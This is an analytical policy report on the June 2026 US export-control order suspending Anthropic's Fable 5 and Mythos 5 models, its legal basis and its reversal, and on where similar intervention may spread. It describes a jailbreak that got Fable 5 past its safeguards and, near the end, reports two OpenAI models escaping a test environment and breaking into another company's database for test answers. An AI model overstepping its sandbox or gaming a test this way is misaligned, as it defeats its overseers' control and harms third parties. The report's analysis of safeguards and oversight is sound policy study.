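# Where Government Intervention in Advanced AI Is Likely to Spread: Cybersecurity, Biosecurity, Chemical Engineering, Autonomous Systems and Military Uses

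## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Governments intervene in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when they act to change whether, when, to whom or on what terms an AI model is available. For several years the United States did this mainly by restricting exports of the chips that developers need to train and run large models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order applying export law to two models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known US use of such powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. By then many lawyers and policy analysts had concluded that more such orders would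 follow. The next could again concern cybersecurity, or it could concern biology, chemistry, autonomous systems or military work, where capable models also raise security concerns.

### One model, sold in two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that both products share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that a developer puts around a model). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* ranked Fable 5 first on Humanity's Last Exam,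 a benchmark of very hard academic questions, with 53.3% compared with 45.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic split the product because skill with software is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Engineers who repair a flaw and intruders who exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic therefore screened Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request or an answer seems to involve help with an attack. To leave a margin for error, the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. The margin was much wider than for any earlier launch, and users complained.

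A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks probably harmless requests that the safeguards block as a margin of safety, narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company doubts that any developer can prevent all jailbreaks, and it warned at the launch of Fable 5 that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

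Safeguards of this sort depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and no one can recall it. *The Shift*, an analysis by the research division of the security company Recorded Future, gives the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as an example. Anthropic keeps its parameters private and serves its models over the internet, which is why a single letter to the company could make Fable 5 unavailable in an evening.

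### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large US banks planned to use the model. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes (2026), he forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export (a "deemed export"). Sources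 told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone while keeping its other models available. Some of the people who build and maintain the two suspended models are themselves foreign nationals, a further difficulty that Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

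Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted a total shutdown and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The best support for this reading is a remark by an unnamed official, first reported by Axios, that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. The remark suggests that foreign users were not the only concern.

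The government gave little justification for the order. Reuters' Freifeld, who reported from a copy of the letter, wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. Bloomberg's reporters also saw a copy and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible because he named a danger but offered no facts to support it. Anthropic learned of the jailbreak concern only by word of mouth. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

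Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort" in a remark to Politico and claimed that the administration had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. But a person close to the company told Freifeld that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received its approval. Both statements could be true if Amazon's finding reached officials after they gave their approval.

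Other explanations circulated. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but he notes that it rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Froman adds a rumour about a South Korean telecommunications company with which Anthropic had shared the model, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Any forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. If a jailbreak prompted the order, other developers should expect the same treatment, since all their models have jailbreaks, but if the quarrel prompted it, the order is poor evidence of how the government will treat anyone else.

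### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order and disputed it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that the finding was narrow. It said that nobody had shown it a universal jailbreak, or even a limited one that had led to harm, and that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known.

Anthropic also claimed that other models could do the same, and later published supporting tests. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but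 it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could check.

The broadest objection is to the standard used to justify the recall. Every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so if one is enough to justify a recall, the government may recall any of them. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The reasoning is sound, but it applies here only if the finding is as minor as Anthropic says, and there was no agreed scale for judging that. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

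*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by lawyers at the London firm Mishcon de Reya, asks how Anthropic could describe its Mythos-class models as exceptionally dangerous and also say that a jailbreak of one yielded nothing its rivals did not already offer. The two claims are compatible because the danger lies in what the model can do with its safeguards off, and on Anthropic's account the Amazon technique left nearly all of them on. The criticism is stronger against the decision to launch. A company that expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually is relying on its ability to notice and respond quickly, and a government may reasonably want a say in whether that is good enough.

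In the same statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse deployment when outside assessors find unacceptable risk. Neither side denied that a government may stop a model, so the dispute was over evidence and procedure.

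### How the order ended

Lutnick loosened the restrictions on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote to the company that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, but limiting it to a short list of vetted users is itself a safeguard, and a government can inspect such a list far more easily than a classifier.

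On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over access for its other partners. In his letter, which Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes from Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

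Anthropic made a modest technical change, training a new classifier which, it says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that assessment covered the old safeguards, the department had restricted a model whose protections its own testers rated highly.

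Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues earlier cooperation. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for reimposing it.

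Lutnick's public remarks focus more on the government's relationship with Anthropic than on the jailbreak. On the day of the withdrawal, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The word "approve" is striking because an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. When Axios asked him in September whether he trusted Amodei, he answered that the administration trusted Anthropic and added, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, 2026, *Lutnick*). Anthropic had added a filter and agreed to closer supervision without changing the underlying model, and the supervision looks more important than the filter.

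### Who expects more, and why

Several observers expect the government to act like this again. Transformer wrote within days of the order that if the administration thinks a model is too dangerous, "it can and will use its powers to force it off the market." Froman considered it settled that the government, not the companies, will decide which models or uses are too dangerous. Spencer Fane's lawyers expect export control to remain an emergency tool and government evaluation before release to become standard. A more cautious legal analysis on Mondaq says officials may apply export-control concepts to models more often.

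The simplest reason for these forecasts is that the government has shown it has the power and is willing to use it. Hoefer argues that when a technology moves faster than rulemaking, officials decide case by case, each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents together begin to work like a rule that nobody deliberately wrote. A second case came almost at once, when the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI did so, but objected that this should not become "the long-term default". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the two episodes as part of one shift towards ad hoc government control. The shift extends beyond the United States. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* relays reports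 that Chinese officials were considering limits on exports of their own best models.

Much of the commentary on the order is advice, which is weak evidence of what a government will do. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for restricting a deployed model, a written finding of harm before any emergency order, and automatic expiry after thirty days. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Axios that a technically capable agency should regularly assess the strongest models inside each company, say every quarter, instead of waiting for a release. Greenberg Traurig tells companies to prepare in case other models face controls, which a company can do even if it thinks such controls are unlikely.

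Recorded Future expects voluntary reviews to become mandatory in practice but concedes that the Fable order may prove an isolated case. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), sees the quick reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere.

Almost all the forecasts concern other models rather than other fields. The closest to a forecast about fields is a letter of 18 June to Lutnick from four members of Congress, two from each party (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wrote that the implications of the precedent "extend well beyond any single company or model", and they named cybersecurity, national defence, scientific research, critical infrastructure, software development and healthcare among the sectors that now depend on frontier models. They argued that a sudden shutdown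 would hurt these sectors, but they did not predict an order in each of them or mention biological or chemical weapons. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026), Katherine Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, connects the government's new attitude with the growing use of autonomous AI in security and warfare.

Most of these writers do not go as far as the broader expectation, which is that governments will intervene in a similar way wherever capable models affect security, and that the pressure to do so will grow as people use models where an error or misuse could kill, cause large losses or damage national security. By the end of June, GPT-5.6 was already a case of further intervention over cyber capabilities. For biology, chemistry, autonomous systems and the military, the Anthropic order is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on what a government could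 control in each field.

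## Kinds of government intervention and the legal powers behind them

Short of shutting down a model, a worried government can ask questions about it, test it, urge the developer to hold it back, refuse to buy it or require a licence. Each of these counts as an intervention if officials do it to affect the model's availability. A senator's speech criticising the model is only pressure, and it leads to intervention only if someone with power over the model acts on it.

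### Seven kinds of intervention, weakest first

Interventions are most usefully ranked by how much choice they leave the developer. By that measure, a demand for information is the weakest. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The developers could still release any model they liked. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts.

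Voluntary testing before release has less legal force, since the developer may refuse, but it lets officials learn more because they can examine the model themselves before the public gets it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major US developers had agreed to such tests by CAISI before the June order. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements because Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis.

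Officials need no statute to ask a developer to limit a release, but the request carries weight because of what may follow a refusal. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause its new models and sent the export letter only when that failed. When officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic receive the export letter after, by the officials' account, refusing their request.

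Conditions of purchase rest on the president's authority over what federal agencies buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer can avoid such terms by not selling to the government. The revenue it would lose depends on how much the government buys from it, and a developer that has built its business around defence contracts would lose a great deal.

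A licence requirement means that a company cannot supply a model without permission. The order of 12 June imposed one under the export statute of 2018. Suspension or recall goes further and takes a model away from people who already use it. Lutnick did this indirectly, through a licence requirement that Anthropic could not meet in time. Italy's data-protection authority had acted more directly in March 2023, when it used European privacy law to stop OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks.

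The strongest measure is compelled supply, because under all the others a developer can still withdraw from the market. The Defense Production Act again provides the power. It lets a president order a company to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work. In the clearest example, which comes from outside AI, Trump used the act in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. It is much less clear that a president could use it to make a developer remove safeguards from a model, because that is closer to demanding a new product than to demanding priority for an existing one. Since the same act can also support the weakest measure, the law a government invokes is a poor guide to how forcefully it intends to intervene.

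### What makes a measure similar to the June order

Forecasts of "similar" intervention mean little unless "similar" is defined. The definition needs to be narrower than any rule about AI, since such rules have existed for years, and broader than an export letter to Anthropic, which may never happen again.

Four features set the June order apart from ordinary regulation: it targeted named models, came from the executive, rested on security grounds, and changed who could use the models. A measure counts as similar if it has all four, though its target may be a single model or a defined class of models. It does not need legal force, because an informal request that keeps GPT-5.6 from the public has the same effect on users as a letter backed by penalties.

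| Measure | Named model or class? | Act of the executive? | Security grounds? | Changes who may use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic limiting its own Mythos model, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| EU request for information | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
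| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, within defence work |
| Italy's 2023 action on ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A company's decision to limit its own model does not count as government intervention, because no official has acted. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for the public and gave it to a few dozen organisations and the US government, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq. Such cases are hard to classify from outside, because officials can make a request in private and the company may prefer to present the result as its own caution. Any count of interventions based on public documents will therefore be too low.

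The voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed with Trump commits their companies to internal controls and outside audits but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. No user gained or lost access to a model because of it. An EU request for information does not change users' access either, although it can be the first step towards an order that does.

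The purchasing ban is the hardest case to classify, because a government department that stops buying a product is usually just a customer changing suppliers. But the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain also affects what its contractors may use, and to that extent it counts as intervention. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's security grounds. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* covers a later appeals ruling that accepted the Pentagon's reasons.

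### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally puts an item on a published list under a classification number, so exporters can check in advance whether they need a licence for a given item, destination and customer.

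BIS can impose a licence requirement quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a specific item or recipient. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS can skip the public comment period that precedes an ordinary rule, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. BIS had mostly used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede a broader public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so they can be an early sign of where policy is going.

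The letter makes supply without a BIS licence an offence. How close that comes to a ban depends on how quickly BIS grants licences and to whom. A chipmaker with one doubtful customer can hold back that shipment and apply for a licence, whereas Anthropic would have had to apply on behalf of every foreigner who used its models.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown analyse in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the regulation behind his warning about military intelligence users, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach such users in certain countries. The second ground fits the order badly, because the order covered a Canadian accountant as much as a Russian intelligence officer.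 Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for applying the regulation so broadly.

Under the deemed-export rule, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague on a temporary work visa, the law treats the engineer as having exported it to India. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident. It was written when people shared technology through blueprints and laboratory visits and employers knew who was receiving it, but an online service like Anthropic's does not know this about its users.

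### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Everything above assumes that users of a model receive something that export law controls. But when someone in Paris sends a question to a model running in Oregon and gets a reply, it is unclear what has left the United States.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Most lawyers would accept that sending weights abroad is an export of technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who work with the files, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

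Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's replies to users abroad could count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build controlled hacking software might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the serious objection that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to build. The same licence would have been needed whether an answer was harmless or dangerous.

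So the order depends on the boldest theory, that using the running model is an export. BIS had told companies the opposite about cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. It advised that remote access is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a "release", because a release must reveal the technology.

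The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce part of what the model can do, then access does slowly leak technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An expert can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude the finished program from the deemed-export rule. If that laborious process does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

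The critics have the better case on the existing text. BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to remote access, and agencies do not usually ask Congress for powers they already have. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but he too doubts that remote use is an export.

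BIS has since claimed more authority over remote use, but only of chips. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS can attach conditions to the chips' later use because they are physically shipped abroad, whereas a model that stays on American servers involves no such shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule formally removed the one published control on model weights, a Biden-era measure that the Trump administration had never enforced. Officials who want to restrict a model through export law are therefore left with the private letter, unless they write a new public control. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a temporary classification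 that would set out the technical parameters of concern for all developers.

The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind most sanctions protects "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers sanctions law a weaker tool still.

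### What a court could review

Someone who thinks a US agency has broken the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comment on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The 2018 export control act, as published on govinfo, exempts its functions from nearly all of this, including the general provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but cannot win simply by showing that they weighed the evidence badly. The exemption therefore removed the most natural legal argument for Anthropic, whose main complaint was that the government had overreacted to a minor jailbreak.

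The 2018 act sets out steps for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had followed those steps before it treated the models as emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered the question at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported him saying that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none. If he is right, a commerce secretary acting alone can cut off foreign users' access to a model.

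Legion, a US customer that builds software for litigators, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it claimed that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and Legion then dropped the case, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

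A court may never rule on an order that lasts a few weeks, even if its legal basis is doubtful. The developer under the order has the strongest reason to sue, but it also needs the government's goodwill to get its model back, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Customers risk less by suing, but their claims weaken once the order ends. Doubtful legal authority is therefore only a modest reason to expect fewer such orders.

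### The order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had seemed to promise a gentler approach when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build two things.

The first was a classified benchmark that tests how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides with advice from other officials which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The definition depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside it.

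The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than a month. To get the models to some users sooner, Trump also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, including covered models where appropriate.

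Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Many readers took this as a promise that there would be no compulsory licences, but Lutnick imposed one ten days later.

The two acts are legally compatible because the clause only stops officials from using section 3 as authority for a licensing system. It does not take away powers they hold under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that Congress has given to each department. Lutnick relied on the export statute of 2018, so he did not need authority from the June order. His letter also concerned exports of two existing models, while the clause covers the development and release of new ones. A developer who believed that he had broken the spirit of the order could not sue on that ground, since section 5 creates no enforceable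 rights. To prevent a repetition, a president would have to instruct the Commerce Department not to use its export powers in this way, and Trump's order contains no such instruction.

The clause has lost most of its political value, because a developer deciding whether to hand over a model now knows that the same government can restrict it by letter. Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder outcome, in which voluntary frameworks with wide participation become expected practice and companies that stay out face informal pressure.

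A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework secret.

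The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps) that are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but that officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". Developers are to submit models close to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it. If the report about employee access is accurate, the framework goes further than the order suggested, because it would restrict what a company does with its own model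 internally.

Open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, appear to be outside the framework. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to see closed models as government-approved and avoid the rest.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring the proposed FRONTIER Act, objects more to who does the oversight than to oversight itself, and wants a civilian agency in charge. Thierer's description is fair if developers cannot safely decline a review. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests they cannot, although OpenAI agreed to that limited release before the framework existed.

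### Powers in Europe, the American states, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 expressly provides for the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model, and the United States has no equivalent statute. Developers of such models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ropes & Gray contrasts this mandatory system with the voluntary American one, but since June the difference has been smaller in practice than in law, because American officials have shown that they can remove a model within hours. The Commission has clearer authority but a slower procedure, in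 which the developer can expect reasons and a hearing.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. It exempts open-weight models from some duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. Developers may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people. A recall over any of the first three would pass the test of similarity. European law already treats biology, chemistry and autonomous software as grounds for action, whereas the American benchmark concerns only cyber capability. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

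American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws rely on publicity and penalties and do not require the state to approve each release. California also uses its purchasing power, through a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. Illinois has regulated a specific use of AI, with an August 2025 law that bars companies from offering AI therapy in place of a licensed professional.

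State measures like these would not meet the test of similarity even if they spread widely, because they do not change who may use a named model on security grounds. Their future is also uncertain, because in December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding depend on states not having "onerous" ones, according to McDermott.

Britain has no statute that lets ministers approve or withdraw a frontier model. It relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off. But if the institute found something alarming in an American model, ministers would depend on the company or the US government to act.

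China has the strictest rules for entering the market. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this is a licence, and it is aimed mainly at political content rather than weapons or hacking. China also restricts the export of certain technologies without permission. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Officials could use the same list to impose the limits on AI model exports that they were reportedly considering this summer, but those limits would come too late for models that Chinese companies have already published as open weights.

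## Why deployment in high-stakes settings raises pressure to intervene

Legal power explains how a government could withdraw a model, but not why it would want to. Most forecasts of further intervention assume that officials will want to do so increasingly often. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, comes close to explaining why when she expects frontier models to keep passing new capability thresholds, increasing the pressure to keep them out of the wrong hands while defenders catch up. Pressure here means demand for government intervention from officials, legislators, the public or firms.

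Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Frontier models are gaining capabilities that could cause grave harm.
2. Safeguards reduce the risk of that harm but do not remove it.
3. Wider deployment gives the remaining risk more occasions to turn into harm, above all in high-stakes settings, where one error or misuse could cause deaths, large losses or damage to national security.
4. The public holds its government responsible for harm of this kind.
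5. So pressure on governments to intervene grows as deployment widens.

### Misuse and failure on the job

The argument covers two different ways for a model to do damage, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to help do harm. The danger depends on what the model can do and who can get access to it. A criminal who wants to use a model to break into a power company needs a subscription or a stolen account and a way past the safeguards, whether or not the company itself uses AI. He does not become more dangerous if a thousand hospitals adopt the same model. The same is true of other cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.

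Failure on the job happens when a model makes a mistake in its assigned work, without anyone intending harm. The damage depends on the work. Software that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may only spoil a photo album, but the same error in a self-driving car can kill someone. The model need not be a frontier model. The main cases are self-driving machines, military systems and AI agents, which are models connected to tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece about such agents, argues that the danger depends less on what a model knows than on what it can reach and which permissions it has.

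| Premise | Misuse | Failure on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Needed, since the capability is the danger | Not needed: a mediocre model can kill if it controls a vehicle |
| Imperfect safeguards | Needed: refusals, filters and access rules sometimes fail | Needed, but the safeguards are testing, limited permissions and human supervision |
| Wider deployment | Only wider access matters, whatever the setting | Needed, since the setting creates the danger |
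| Government responsibility | Needed | Needed |

The claim that pressure to intervene grows as models move into high-stakes settings therefore applies directly only to the risk that a model fails at the work it was deployed to do. Misuse becomes more likely with any deployment that gives more strangers access to a capable model, even if nearly all of them use it for harmless tasks such as homework.

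The June order was about misuse. Officials worried about a jailbreak and foreign intelligence services, and nobody complained that Fable 5 had made a serious mistake in use. The order is therefore poor evidence that high-stakes deployment leads to intervention, though it does support the view that dangerous capability combined with broad access can.

A government that fears misuse wants to limit who can use the model. If it fears instead that the model will fail at a task, it can leave the model on sale and restrict the task, for instance by requiring a human to approve each action or by taking a fleet of driverless taxis off the road. Such a measure may be severe, but it resembles the June order only if officials impose it on security grounds and it changes who may use a model.

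Agents that can hack belong partly to both patterns. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* recounts how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into another company's database to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack that company, so this was a failure on the job. But the models could do it only because they had the skills that officials fear criminals will use.

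### Capabilities and safeguards

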